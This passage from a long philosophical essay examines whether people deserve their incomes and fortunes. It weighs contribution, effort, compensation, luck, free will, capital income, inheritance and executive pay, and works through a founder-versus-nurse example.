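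Not all rich people are innovators, and Solow complains in his letter in Equitable Growth that Mankiw writes as if most of the top 1% were. Mankiw does give separate evidence that chief executives don't earn so much only because friendly boards overpay them. Executive pay has risen faster in closely held firms, where a controlling owner has reason to prevent overpayment, than in public companies, and companies that go private tend to raise it. This is good evidence that owners think these executives are worth the money, but it doesn't show that society gains as much as the owners do, since an executive can also raise profits by weakening competition. Mankiw accepts that a trader who reacts to news a fraction of a second before his rivals may earn far more than the social value of his work.

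### Contribution as a standard for judging markets

Some philosophers use the contribution principle to criticise actual incomes, as Miller does when he suggests that desert could guide a society's choice of rules. Sidgwick's monopolist is then no objection to the principle, because he receives more than he would under competition and so more than he deserves. Miller also thinks that desert does not fix an absolute sum for an employee's work. To judge what the employee deserves, we have to compare his performance with other people's and look at what different jobs pay. If the existing distribution is radically unjust, there may be no definite answer. This comparative view partly avoids Baumann's demand for a function, though we would still need to know how much more a better performance deserves.

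In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) examines six types of economic rent and reaches the stronger conclusion that people deserve none of them and that justice does not prevent the state from taking them. This is hard to accept because it would cover the last $5,000 of the nurse's salary as well as $55 million of the founder's $60 million. The conclusion is more convincing about rents from monopoly or political favours, which the recipient could receive without contributing anything extra.

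The founder's rent is somewhere in between. Her million sales bring in $100 million, of which she keeps $60 million, so each copy costs $40 to make. If anyone could copy the product freely, competition would push the price down towards $40 and leave her with almost nothing for inventing it. That seems less than she deserves. But how much more she gets depends on how long her patent lasts, and we can't work out from the contribution principle how long that should be. Economists usually treat this as a question about incentives, and ask how much protection inventors need to keep inventing.

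## Effort, talent and luck

Contribution is only one thing that might make someone deserve an income. The founder could also say she deserves her fortune because she worked hard for it, or because it makes up for what she went through. Some philosophers have thought that good people deserve to do well simply because they are good. How much she and the nurse each deserve would depend on which of these desert bases is used.

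### What effort, hardship and virtue would pay

Suppose the founder worked 70 hours a week for ten years, or 35,000 hours in all, while the nurse worked 40 hours a week, or 20,000 hours, and earned $800,000. If pay should be proportional to effort and they tried equally hard in each hour, the founder deserves 1.75 times as much as the nurse, or $1.4 million. Her market earnings were $60 million, 75 times the nurse's pay. Even if each of her hours took three times as much effort as one of the nurse's, she would deserve only $4.2 million. This principle sets only the ratio between their pay, so the founder could keep her $60 million if the nurse received about $34 million, assuming equal effort per hour.

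Effort is an attractive basis for desert because people seem to control it. The political philosopher Brian Barry, quoted in Jackson's *Desert after Rawls* (1984), thought that people control nothing else, so effort is all we can praise or reward. But Jackson points out that if effort were the only basis, a man would deserve more than a woman for doing the same job whenever he found it harder. Miller avoids the worst cases like this by counting effort only when it is sensibly directed at producing something valuable. On his version, a second founder who worked as long and as sensibly as the first, but whose product failed because a rival launched earlier, has made just as much of the effort that counts.

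Feinberg thought that people can deserve income only as compensation for burdens. Suppose the founder gave up a job that paid $150,000 a year for 2,000 hours' work. Over ten years she lost $1.5 million in salary. She also worked 1,500 extra hours a year, worth about another $1.1 million at her old hourly rate. On this view she would deserve about $2.6 million, plus something for the risk of failure. She would have started the company for $5 million, so unless she loved the work too much to notice its burdens, they can't have warranted much more compensation than that.

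The nurse does better on this basis. Suppose an untrained clerk with regular hours earns $65,000. If the nurse gave up $120,000 in wages while she trained, $3,000 a year would repay her over a forty-year career, ignoring interest. If she deserves an extra $8 for each hour of night work, she should get another $16,000 a year. Her pay would then be $84,000, slightly more than the hospital gives her. These amounts are debatable, but no plausible change would bring the founder near $60 million.

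Leibniz and the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross held that justice requires happiness in proportion to virtue. This principle does not set a specific salary for anyone. If the founder and the nurse are equally good people, and money adds equally to their happiness, they should have the same income. If the founder suffers from depression, she may deserve a higher income than the nurse, but not because of her sales figures.

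In a passage quoted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Rawls described this ideal as "happiness according to virtue" and rejected it. His point that market incomes don't follow moral worth is a good objection to the claim that the founder earned $60 million by being virtuous, but not to paying the nurse for working nights, which the hospital can do without judging her character. Miller accepts that ordinary claims about economic desert involve moral judgements, since people who say that someone deserves to succeed mean through honest work, not through cheating like Gordon Gekko in the film *Wall Street*. But in that case people have to be honest to deserve a reward, while the reward itself is for something else.

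### The argument from luck

Rawls also made some remarks about talent and upbringing that threaten effort and contribution as well as virtue. Many readers have found the following argument in them:

1. Nobody deserves her native talents or her upbringing.
2. How hard a person tries also depends on her talents and upbringing.
3. A person deserves what she gains by using something only if she deserves to have that thing.
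4. Therefore, nobody deserves more than anybody else.

Rawls certainly accepted the claim about talents and upbringing. In a later book, which a commenter on Bertram's post quotes, he called the claim about native talents a truism and asked who would deny it. It is less clear whether he meant to draw the conclusion. Bertram reads the passage as being about how a society should choose its rules, not about what people deserve once the rules are in place. On his reading, talented people have no right to have their interests count for more when the rules are chosen.

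In *Moral Luck*, Friedman extends the argument from wealth to moral character. If what you deserve can depend only on you, and nobody chose to have loving parents, then good people deserve no more than bad people, just as the rich deserve no more than the poor. A man who became a concentration camp guard did nothing to deserve being born a German in 1920, so on this reasoning his guilt is largely undeserved too. Friedman regards this as a puzzle, and most people who use the argument against the rich would not want to use it to defend the guard.

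The claim about effort is too weak for the argument. Rawls wrote that a person's abilities and alternatives *influence* her effort, and that her character depends "in large part" on fortunate circumstances. Jackson points out that Rawls drops these qualifications by the time he rejects desert, and never discusses the part of a person's character that circumstances don't explain. The philosopher George Sher adds that having an ability is different from using it. Suppose that two sisters with the same talents and upbringing both become nurses, and one spends her evenings studying for a specialist qualification while the other watches television. The only evidence that the first was born with more capacity for effort is that she tried harder, so explaining the difference this way assumes that people can never try harder than they do.

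The claim that people must deserve whatever they use to become deserving leads to a regress. If the nurse deserves a raise for careful work, she must deserve her carefulness. Perhaps she deserves it because she practised as a student, but then she must deserve the patience that let her practise, and so on back to before she had done anything. Alan Zaitchik called this the requirement of "deserving to deserve". Nobody could meet it, so under it the nurse doesn't deserve her raise and an injured worker doesn't deserve compensation, any more than the founder deserves millions. Schmidtz jokes in *How to Deserve* that, on this view, our chance to be deserving "ended with the big bang". *Rawls and Desert*, a libertarian blog post, adds that calling someone's talent "undeserved" is hardly a criticism if nothing could have counted as deserving it.

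Nozick, Zaitchik, Sher and Miller all reject the requirement, holding that people can deserve things on the basis of features they don't deserve to have. A cook who makes an excellent dinner from ingredients a neighbour gave her deserves credit for it, although she did nothing to deserve the ingredients. Miller imagines a talented person who admits she was lucky in her abilities, but says she chose to develop them and uses them voluntarily to benefit others. She asks for a reward proportional to the value of her contribution. Rawls had appealed to "fixed points of our considered judgments", and Miller replies that the requirement to deserve one's own abilities is not one of them.

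Miller finds the same mistake in Sidgwick, who went straight from saying that lucky accidents make nobody deserving to saying the same of inborn skills. A surgeon who trips, knocks over a bottle and discovers a new antiseptic has produced a benefit by accident. But a surgeon who uses her steady hands to perform a difficult operation has done what she set out to do. Even if the first surgeon deserves nothing, it doesn't follow that the second deserves nothing.

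The first of Nozick's two further objections was that the difference principle also depends on undeserved talent. Under Rules B, which Rawls would choose for the sake of the cleaners, the founder gets $2 million largely because she has a talent that other people lack. If any distribution that arises partly from morally arbitrary facts is itself arbitrary, then so is Rawls's. Rawls can reply that he never said the founder deserves the $2 million. But then his distribution must be just for some reason other than the absence of luck, and someone who defends rewards based on desert can say the same about them.

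His other objection was that Rawls explains away people's choices. If everything noteworthy about the founder, including her decision to develop her talents, comes from outside her, it is hard to see why a theory of justice should care so much about her dignity and her freedom to choose. This is a serious problem for someone who values autonomy and accepts the luck argument in full, but less of one for someone who thinks only that the founder's choices explain part of her success.

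### Talent that is merely unequal and unchosen

Hurka pointed out to Miller that the condition behind the luck argument can require either that people deserve the features on which they base their claims, which starts the regress, or that they control those features. Requiring control avoids the regress as long as people can control what they do without also controlling everything that made them who they are.

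Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, defends a version of this weaker condition: people deserve something on a certain basis only to the extent that they are responsible for that basis. In his example, Daisy and another applicant to a prestigious school are equally talented and work equally hard, and Daisy's qualifications are better only because her family could afford better teaching. She is partly responsible for her qualifications, but not for the difference between hers and the other applicant's, so she doesn't deserve the place more.

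Suppose another woman worked as hard and as sensibly as the founder on a similar product, but made only $1 million because she was born with less talent for design. If Napoletano is right, the founder deserves no more than this woman insofar as inborn talent explains the gap. Both still deserve more than someone who never tried, because the weaker argument takes talent out of the comparison but leaves effort. By that standard, the founder deserves an amount much closer to $1.4 million than to $60 million.

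Mulligan, who denies that anyone deserves economic rents, has tried to defend rewards for talent with an argument from metaphysics. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. If our genes determine our innate talents, we could not have had different innate talents. Luck requires that things could have gone differently, so Mulligan concludes that our talents are not a matter of luck.

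Napoletano replies that even if people's talents are not a matter of luck, it is still luck that other people want them. Several leading chess players earned far more after the television series *The Queen's Gambit* made chess fashionable, partly because streaming platforms already existed. Mulligan's view also implies that the second-best musician in a country would deserve more if the best one had never been born. Napoletano's deeper objection is that responsibility matters more than luck. Even if a founder could not have been born without her talent for design, she did nothing to bring it about. This objection seems right, because nobody deserves credit for seven being a prime number, even though that isn't luck either.

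Miller partly answers the point about demand. Someone choosing an occupation can find out how many people already offer the same service, and we can reasonably expect her to consider this. The founder can claim some credit for making a product that people wanted, as can a student who trains as a nurse because hospitals are short of nurses. But a person can choose only among the things she could learn to do well. Napoletano quotes Michael Sandel's example of a champion arm wrestler, who may be as good at arm wrestling as LeBron James is at basketball, though almost nobody will pay to watch him.

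Miller thinks talent should count for something, because the ordinary idea of desert has never required that people control everything that affects their performance. The fastest runner deserves the medal even if she was born with unusual lungs. People also seem to judge incomes this way. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) describes a survey of the American population in which respondents accepted inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, even after the researchers allowed for beliefs about what people control.

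The medal is a special case, though, because a race exists to find out who is fastest, and there would be little point in holding it if the organisers discounted inborn speed. Nobody set up the economy to find out who has the most talent for design, so it is less obvious why the founder's gift should give her a claim to more money. T. M. Scanlon, whose view Miller discusses, thinks that people can deserve praise and admiration for what they contribute, but not higher pay. Miller replies that if a society already has other good reasons to pay people unequally, it can use desert to decide who gets the higher pay. That may justify giving a well-paid job to the more deserving of two candidates, but it doesn't settle how much the job should pay, and the founder's case is difficult because of the size of her reward.

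Even those who would discount talent have to work out how much of someone's success it explains. Sidgwick thought this was impossible. Skelton, in *Sidgwick on Free Will and Ethics*, replies that we can often make reasonable estimates, and that Sidgwick himself suggested how to make this easier. If all children had access to the best education, upbringing would explain less of the difference in what they achieve. Moriarty (2005), in *The Epistemological Argument Against Desert*, rejects the objection that genes and environment undermine some claims of desert but we can't tell which. He argues that justice is important enough to be worth some loss of efficiency, and he tries to construct a practical measure of desert.

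Claims for compensation survive the luck argument. The nurse who asks for extra pay for working nights wants to make up for a hardship, and her claim doesn't depend on whether she was born with the patience for the work. Napoletano notes that desert theorists usually treat compensation as a separate kind of desert, partly because people can deserve it for things they aren't responsible for, as the restaurant's poisoned customers do. The luck argument therefore does the least damage to compensation, which is the nurse's strongest basis for higher pay but justifies only a small part of the founder's fortune.

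### If nobody has free will

Some philosophers think that nobody deserves anything. Galen Strawson, quoted in Smilansky's *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, and that to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be the cause of yourself, at least in certain crucial mental respects. He concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything. His argument is much like the regress about deserving to deserve, but he accepts where it leads, so he would not be moved by the objection that it also implies the nurse does not deserve the raise.

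Sidgwick wrote that if everything excellent in a person's actions ultimately has causes outside her, her claim to be repaid for it "appears to vanish". A determinist who still wanted to do justice would then have to give everyone equal happiness, since nobody could deserve more than anyone else. Sidgwick saw no reason for the determinist to exclude animals. He thought this conclusion so paradoxical that people of common sense would give up the search for ideal justice. Miller objects that Sidgwick was supposed to be examining common sense, which on his own account assumes free will, so he shouldn't have used determinism to discredit it.

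The best-known sceptics today, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, deny that anyone has *basic desert*, that is, deserves blame or reward just because of what they did, and not because of an agreement or the effects of blaming or rewarding them. The desert reading says that the rich deserve their wealth in very nearly this sense. In the book review *Michael McKenna, Responsibility and Desert*, Piovarchy (2025) says that sceptics such as Pereboom take basic desert to be the fundamental notion at issue. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom count both deserved reward for admirable actions and deserved punishment for wrong ones as part of basic desert.

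If they are right, the founder can't deserve her fortune in this sense, whether she bases her claim on contribution or effort. The sceptics can still accept other reasons for rewarding people. *Free will skeptics can have their basic desert and eat it too* explains Pereboom's view that we can hold wrongdoers answerable for what they did in order to protect others, reconcile people and improve character. Similarly, a sceptic can support high pay for founders if it leads to useful inventions, and think that the lottery winner is entitled to his prize.

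*Compatibilists* think that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes made those actions inevitable. Smilansky gives the example of a man who chooses schnitzel over spaghetti for lunch. Compatibilists and sceptics agree that he has a choice and would eat spaghetti if he preferred it, and that he would pick schnitzel again if we could rerun the moment with everything exactly the same. They disagree about whether this control is enough for moral responsibility. On Smilansky's account, most adults usually meet the compatibilist's standard for responsibility, but nobody could meet the sceptic's.

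This weaker standard of control matters in practice. A woman who can't stop washing her hands lacks a kind of control that most people have, and therapy can restore it, even if the therapy was bound to succeed. It would be cruel to punish a baby for waking his parents at night for milk, but reasonable to scold a 17-year-old boy who did it. Miller thinks economic desert requires only this sort of control. A person must have intended the result and used her abilities to bring it about, rather than achieving it through a freak accident.

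Ross was a determinist who kept something close to desert without Sidgwick's utilitarian substitute. He held that good actions merit praise and bad actions merit blame, even when those actions were inevitable. Skelton argues similarly that we admire what small children make without thinking they have any significant kind of free will, so determinism gives us no obvious reason to stop admiring a scientist who cures a disease. A determinist can therefore admire the founder for building her company, but Ross's argument doesn't show that we owe her any money.

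Smilansky thinks each side is partly right. Respect for people requires us to take their choices seriously, which includes rewarding them when they deserve it by the compatibilist's standard. But the sceptic is right that something important is missing, since nobody ultimately made herself. This middle position seems more plausible than either extreme, and it would weaken the founder's claim without removing it. Even full compatibilism would not give her a claim to all of the $60 million, because although she controlled how she spent her 35,000 hours, she didn't control whether the result had a million buyers or only a thousand.

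### Deserved punishment and deserved wealth

Many people who think that criminals deserve their punishment doubt that the rich deserve their wealth. Rawls thought that desert might have a basic role in criminal justice, but not in the distribution of income. In *Against the Asymmetry of Desert*, Moriarty (2003) finds this combination strange. If people should get the punishments they deserve, it seems they should also get the economic benefits they deserve. He considers four justifications for treating the two differently and rejects them all.

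Samuel Scheffler defended Rawls by arguing that what a person deserves depends only on facts about her, whereas a just income depends on what everyone else has. On his view, a court can decide how much a thief deserves to suffer without looking at anybody else, but nobody can work out a nurse's fair salary without considering what others have. Hurka disagrees in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic*, and Miller replies that desert is often comparative, as when two equally good nurses are paid differently. Deserved punishment also seems partly comparative, since a thief who gets two years can complain if an equally guilty thief gets six months.

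In an earlier paper, *Control, Desert and the Difference between Distributive and Retributive Justice* (2006), Smilansky traced the difference to how control works in the two kinds of justice. There is clearly some such difference. Almost any adult can avoid robbing a bank without special talent, but very few people could build a company worth millions, however hard they tried. A bank robber who complains of bad luck can usually be told that he only had to not rob the bank, but there is no similar reply to someone who worked as hard as a successful founder and stayed poor.

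This contrast makes it easier to deserve punishment than to deserve a fortune, but some people could still deserve higher pay. The nurse, for example, controls how carefully she works. Unequal luck is also a problem for punishment, because violent homes or mental illness gave some criminals much less chance than others to stay out of trouble. Moriarty (2013), in *Smilansky, Arneson, and the Asymmetry of Desert*, argues that Smilansky's defence fails and suggests that a consequentialist reason based on Richard Arneson's work does better.

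Giving people what they deserve may cost more in economic life than in criminal justice. A court investigates one act by one defendant, while a government that paid everyone by desert would have to assess millions of workers every year. Moriarty concludes that desert can't play the same role in both areas, though it can still be important in the economy. *What Does Desert Cost?* (2015) challenges even this partial defence. A high cost of measuring desert would be a reason not to base a whole pay system on it, but it would not show that the founder deserves nothing, or that she deserves what the market happened to give her.

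Scepticism about free will doesn't depend on any of these differences, and in theory it undermines deserved wealth as thoroughly as deserved punishment. The practical effects are also similar, since people would no longer receive wealth or punishment purely because they deserved it. Skelton describes a proposal by Pereboom and Caruso to treat dangerous criminals like people with a serious infectious disease. The state may confine them to protect others, but it must treat them no more harshly than necessary and release them once they are no longer dangerous. The equivalent for the founder would be to let her keep only as much as is needed to get useful companies started.

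The two cases differ more for someone who is merely unsure whether anyone has free will. Prison does serious harm, so a judge who doubts that a thief deserves to suffer has a strong reason not to make him suffer more than public safety requires. A legislature that doubts whether the founder deserves her fortune has no comparable reason to leave it with her. A tax would make her somewhat worse off, but leaving the money with her would deprive other people of its benefits, and they are no more responsible for their talents and upbringing than she is for hers.

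## Capital income, risk and inheritance

Contribution, effort and hardship are plausible grounds for deserving wages, because all three come from working. Great fortunes, however, grow mostly through investment returns. Suppose the founder retires with her $60 million and invests it in a fund that returns 5% a year. In the first year she makes $3 million, nearly as much as the nurse earns in forty years. If she lives on other savings and leaves the fund alone, it will hold about $125 million after fifteen years. Even if she deserves the first $60 million for her work, justifying the other $65 million or so takes a separate argument.

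Real fortunes also consist mostly of assets that rise in price while their owners hold them. South (2026) reports in *Only 8% of Billionaires Fully Inherited Their Money* that concentrated stakes in companies make up 73% of the average billionaire's portfolio. CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026) reports that the people on the list were worth $8 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion more than a year earlier. The increase averages $3.5 billion for each of the 400 places on the list. Hardly anyone draws a salary near that, so most of the increase must have come from rising asset prices.

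The economist Joan Robinson wrote that "owning capital is not a productive activity", a line the American policy writer Matt Bruenig quotes in *Desert and Capitalism Again*. Carver had made the same objection to Clark about landlords. Bruenig points out that dividends keep arriving when the owner is in a coma, and go to her estate when she dies. Foundations and governments also receive them, and so do people with blind trusts, who don't know what they own.

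Many owners also run their businesses, and they may deserve pay for that. Robinson's point concerns whatever they receive beyond it.

### Two investors and a mattress

Bruenig thinks that anyone who defends capital income as deserved has to name a desert base and show that people with more of it receive more and people with the same amount receive the same. Defenders most often name risk. Bruenig tests whether risk meets this standard with three people who are alike in every relevant way and start with the same sum.

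| | What they do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Buys risky assets | Gains $1,000 |
| B | Buys the same amount of equally risky assets | Loses $100 |
| C | Keeps the money under a mattress | Nothing |

If bearing risk makes people deserving, A and B deserve the same, and both deserve more than C. But A does $1,100 better than B, and B does worse than C, who took no risk. If A and B had split their combined $900 gain in proportion to the risk they took, each would have received $450.

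Critics told Bruenig that risk by definition leads to unequal results, and that capital markets would not work if everyone who took the same risk got the same reward. The second point is a version of the incentive argument. Bruenig agrees with both points and thinks they support his position. He doesn't believe in desert theory himself, and he isn't proposing to pay investors equally.

The philosopher Stephen Kershnar (2005), in *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, defends capitalists' profits but also rejects risk as the basis for deserving them. People take extreme risks when they play the lottery, invest in looking for gold where there is hardly any sign of it, or copy the stunts in the film *Jackass*, but they deserve little for it.

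A better reply to Bruenig is that A and B each deserved a fair gamble, and both got one. If the odds were even, each bought a chance worth $450 on average. But this doesn't make A more deserving than B, and A, like the lottery winner, may be entitled to her winnings without deserving them.

The reply also leaves open how favorable the gamble's terms should be. Suppose the government takes half of every gain and refunds half of every loss. A and B then each have an even chance of gaining $500 or losing $50, for an average gain of $225. If A knew about the tax when she invested, she got the gamble she accepted. To object to the tax, she would have to show that investors deserve better terms.

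She could say that risk is a burden and that the terms should compensate for it. This is reasonable, but it favours small investors. If the founder loses $1 million of her $60 million, she hardly needs to change how she lives. If the nurse loses $20,000, that may be all her emergency savings. The nurse bears a greater burden for each dollar at risk, yet the market offers them both the same return.

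### Judging what people want

Bruenig stipulates that A and B are alike, but in real life A may have noticed something that B missed. The philosopher N. Scott Arnold defended profits along these lines in 1987, arguing that opportunities for profit arise when resources are put to the wrong use, and that entrepreneurs profit by moving them to a better one. Suppose a warehouse earns $10,000 a month storing old furniture, while food companies nearby would pay $30,000 for refrigerated space. Someone who sees this and converts the building makes up to $20,000 more a month, until other owners do the same. If she has misjudged what the food companies want, she bears the loss.

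Arnold thinks that the essential purpose of a market is to direct scarce resources to where people want them, and that what people deserve within an institution depends on the rules that best serve its purpose. Letting entrepreneurs keep their profits encourages them to look for misused resources, gives more resources to people who have used them well, and shows competitors what to copy. Kershnar objects that these are all effects of paying the entrepreneur, whereas desert depends on what she did. Arnold answers that desert within an institution can depend on future effects if the institution's justification does. But that makes his view a form of the incentive reading, much like the ideal-institution account.

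One could drop this part of Arnold's theory and say only that good judgement is a desert base. The warehouse owner saw what others had missed, and other people benefited. This seems to give her a real claim to some reward, but the claim covers less of her income than one might expect. In a passage reprinted in *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, the economist Ludwig von Mises, a great admirer of entrepreneurs, says that profit does not include interest on capital, payment for the entrepreneur's own work or gains from monopoly.

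Suppose a woman has $10 million invested in her company and makes $1.2 million a year from it. She could get $500,000 in interest by lending the money out, and $200,000 by managing someone else's company. That leaves $500,000. If $400,000 of this comes from owning the only suitable harbour site in town, her judgement about customers accounts for at most $100,000.

In a large public company, managers make most of these judgements, but the profits belong to shareholders. An index fund buys every company on a list, so its investors don't have to judge what customers want. Investors who choose their own shares do use judgement, but their success is weak evidence that they judged well. If 1,024 people each toss a coin every year to guess whether the market will rise or fall, we should expect one of them to be right ten years running.

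### Deserving profit by benefiting others

Kershnar thinks capitalists deserve their profits for contributing to other people's welfare. He defines a capitalist as someone who owns a business and controls what it produces. He argues that entrepreneurs profit by finding cheaper ways to produce and distribute things. Cheaper goods let people satisfy more of their preferences, and people generally prefer what is good for them, so profits roughly match how much the capitalist has helped others. He thinks losses are usually deserved too, because they generally come from using resources badly.

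On this view, A may deserve more than B if her money went into something people wanted and his didn't, although neither of them fully controlled the outcome. Kershnar points out that we accept this about criminals, who deserve more punishment for doing more harm even though they don't fully control how much their victims suffer.

The philosopher John Christman objected that the size of a profit depends on competition as well as on the benefit to customers. Suppose two founders, in different industries, each find a way to make a $100 product for $60. The first founder's rivals copy her method within a month, and the price falls to $60. The second founder's rivals need ten years, so she keeps charging almost $100 and makes nearly $40 on every sale. The second founder earns far more for the same improvement, even though her customers gain far less.

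Kershnar replies that competition is only the context in which someone contributes. A baseball player is worth more to his team if his substitute is weak, although the substitute's weakness isn't a benefit that he provides. Kershnar adds that larger improvements bring larger profits, and that every theory of desert has to allow for some things outside a person's control. This is a fair defence when founders face similar competition, but it doesn't explain why the second founder should deserve more than the first. The baseball comparison doesn't help, because a team with a weak substitute gains more from its star player, while the second founder's customers gain less from her.

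Kershnar's argument also depends on the owner having some control. He says that owning a workplace makes changes in it partly attributable to the owner, which is plausible if she chose or approved them. It isn't plausible for an owner in a coma, who fails Kershnar's own condition that people must be responsible for what makes them deserving. The argument is only slightly stronger for ordinary shareholders. Someone who buys an existing share pays its previous owner, not the company. Someone who buys newly issued shares helps finance the company, but without her, another investor would probably have bought them at a slightly lower price.

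### Saving as a sacrifice

Investors could also claim a reward for waiting. Anyone who saves gives up something she could have bought now, and without savings nobody could build factories. The nurse has a good claim to this reward. If she saves $10,000 of her $80,000 salary, she may have to do without a holiday and a better car, so $500 of interest hardly seems excessive.

Suppose the founder spends $1 million in the same year and leaves the other $59 million invested at 5%. She receives $2.95 million, 5,900 times the nurse's interest. But she didn't sacrifice 5,900 times as much, and it is hard to say what she gave up, since she spent more than twelve times the nurse's salary. Kershnar cites the philosopher David Schweickart for the point that, beyond a certain amount of wealth, postponing gratification may not be a sacrifice. He also doubts that it matters when people enjoy themselves,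 unless their waiting does some good.

Bruenig's example is also a problem for this base. C kept the same sum under the mattress, so he gave up as much spending as A and B. If people deserve a reward for saving, all three deserve the same one. An investor can answer that C's savings were no use to anybody, but then she is relying on contribution again.

### What a parent can deserve to give

Being an heir does not give someone a desert base, and parents can't pass theirs on. But perhaps the parents deserve to be able to give their wealth away. Suppose a swimmer wins a medal and gives it to her niece. If an official confiscated it, he would wrong the swimmer as well as the niece, although the niece never swam a race. A founder could similarly say that a tax on her bequest takes away something *she* deserves.

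This is probably the best desert-based defence of inheritance, since it doesn't require the heir to deserve anything. However, it can't justify a bequest larger than the founder deserved, and it works for only one transfer. Suppose her son lives off the returns and leaves the fortune to his own daughter. He didn't deserve the money, so he can't deserve to give it away. The founder could have left it to her granddaughter directly, but at some point her desert must stop determining who holds the money, unless what she did can determine that for ever.

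It's also unclear that deserving money includes deserving to give it away untaxed. The nurse pays sales tax when she buys a car, and few people would say this denies her what she deserves. A large bequest can also affect what other people get. If two equally able and hard-working people want to start companies and only one has an inheritance, the inheritance makes their rewards less likely to match what they do.

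Some heirs deserve money for what they have done themselves. A daughter who gave up her job for ten years to look after her father deserves compensation. Altrata (2026), a firm that collects data on rich people, reports that 23% of the adult children expected to inherit from billionaires already work in the main family business. They may deserve good salaries for that work, but they would deserve the same salaries if their parents left everything to a museum. Many parents seem to care whether their children earn money or only inherit it. Fortune (2025) describes a UBS survey in which 82% of billionaires hoped their children would succeed without relying solely on the inheritance.

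### How much of top wealth people inherit

How many billionaires count as self-made depends on how one classifies people who inherited a fortune and enlarged it. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counts 3,302 billionaires, who own $19.7 trillion. It calls 2,301 of them (about 70%) self-made, and they hold more than two thirds of the wealth. The other 1,001 are "multi-generational", and their number grew by more than 16% in a year. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts 3,795 billionaires with $15.1 trillion in 2025. South reports that Altrata classifies 62% as self-made, 8% as having inherited everything, and 30% as having inherited part of their fortune and created the rest.

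The 8% figure can easily mislead. If an heir receives a $500 million portfolio that grows by 7% a year, she will have about $1.9 billion after twenty years, even if she does nothing. Such growth is hard to separate from growth that an heir brought about herself. South also notes that the self-made share is 13 percentage points higher among people worth $30 million to $1 billion than among billionaires. Inheritance therefore seems to matter more at the very top, which counts against explaining the largest fortunes by effort.

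"Self-made" doesn't mean deserved, either. Forbes rates people from 1 to 10 on how self-made they are, and gives at least a 6 to anyone who built a company or established a fortune independently (Ponciano, 2020, *The Forbes 400 Self-Made Score*). Such people are at least partly responsible for how they became rich, as most accounts of desert require, but they may have done it through hard work, a useful product, a monopoly or a lucky bet. The share of billionaires who are self-made also depends on a country's history. According to City News Service, 98% of China's billionaires are self-made, while inherited wealth still dominates in Europe. China had hardly any large private fortunes to inherit two generations ago, so the difference doesn't show that its billionaires worked harder or contributed more.

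Inheritances are becoming larger. UBS (2025) found that 91 heirs received a record $297.8 billion in one year, an average of about $3.3 billion each. Altrata expects billionaires to pass on $6.6 trillion over the next decade, much of it to almost 5,000 spouses and adult children. It still expects most billionaires to be self-made by then, according to Fortune (2026).

Inherited fortunes also tend to last. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) followed the Forbes 400 from 1982 to 2013 and found that, other things being equal, heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list, but also more likely to slip gradually down it. Heirs' advantage in staying on the list would be surprising if people had to keep contributing to stay rich. It more likely arises because an old fortune is often spread over many assets, while a founder's may depend on a single company.

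### What happens to profits when the owner dies

Bruenig's example of an owner in a coma suggests testing how much of a business owner's income comes from ownership by looking at what happens to profits when the owner is gone. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, using American tax records that linked 11 million private firms to their owners. These were "pass-through" businesses, whose profits the government taxes as the owners' personal income. In 2014, more than 84% of the top 0.1% of earners received some pass-through income.

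Smith and colleagues studied firms whose owners died before old age between 2005 and 2010, having earned over $1 million in the year before their death, and compared them with similar firms whose owners had not died. The two groups' profits had moved closely together before the deaths, but afterward profits at the dead owners' firms fell by 82% relative to the comparison firms and did not recover. A second test used firms that had paid wages to an owner for four years and then stopped, which suggested that the owner had retired. Profits at these firms fell by 83%. After averaging results for several groups of high earners, the researchers attributed about three quarters of top pass-through profits to the owners' "human capital" and the rest to financial capital.

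The study is good evidence that much of what looks like capital income is really payment for work. Among people who make more than $1 million a year, only 35% get most of their income from wages. If three quarters of pass-through profits also count as labour income, the figure is 67%. More than 75% of top earners aged 32 to 34 had parents outside the top 1%. The study therefore supports the argument that high business incomes are justified by contribution, and it makes Robinson's objection less important for many owners who work in their own firms.

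This doesn't show that these owners deserve their profits. Smith and colleagues define human capital to include an owner's networks and reputation, and even her ability to extract rents. Suppose a dentist who makes $1 million a year dies, and most of her patients move to another dentist nearby. Her firm's profits collapse, but the patients may lose very little. When an owner retires, part of the fall in profits is her replacement's salary. The study also found that owners' incomes grew partly because their firms became more productive and partly because owners took a larger share of what the firms produced. Owners' contributions are a more natural explanation for the growth from productivity than for the growth from larger shares.

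The study also provides little evidence about billionaires. A typical firm belonging to someone in the top 0.1% was a regional business with 100 employees and $20 million in sales, such as a car dealer or a large law firm. The data leave out nearly all public companies, yet the biggest fortunes are often held in their shares, which can keep rising long after the owner stops working.

### Executives paid for luck

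Chief executives also get rich by working, so contribution or effort might justify their pay. But in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that a dollar gained by the company raised pay as much when it came from something executives couldn't influence, such as a change in oil prices, as when it came from anything else. This is hard to explain if shareholders set pay to reward good management, but it is what one would expect if executives have gained control over their own pay, which Bertrand and Mullainathan call "skimming".

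Davis and Hausman tested this again in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, with 24 years of data on 78 American oil and gas companies. When oil prices rose by 10%, executives' pay rose by 2%. An executive on $5 million would get another $100,000 because of a price that the world market sets. In a summary of the research, *As Luck Would Have It*, they add that pay was nearly as sensitive to oil prices as to changes in the company's market value generally.

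A more innocent explanation is that companies may compete harder for good executives when oil is expensive, because a good decision about where to drill is then worth more. Mankiw's evidence that controlling owners also pay executives well fits this explanation. But Davis and Hausman found that the effect was larger in companies with more insiders on the board, which competition doesn't obviously explain.

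If an oil executive makes the same decisions in two years but earns more in the second only because the price of oil rose, her effort can't justify the difference. Her contribution can justify it only if we credit her with the higher price. Davis and Hausman also found that executives' pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. This weakens the argument that she accepted the risk of lower pay in return for the chance of higher pay, because executives shared in the good luck and were partly protected from the bad.

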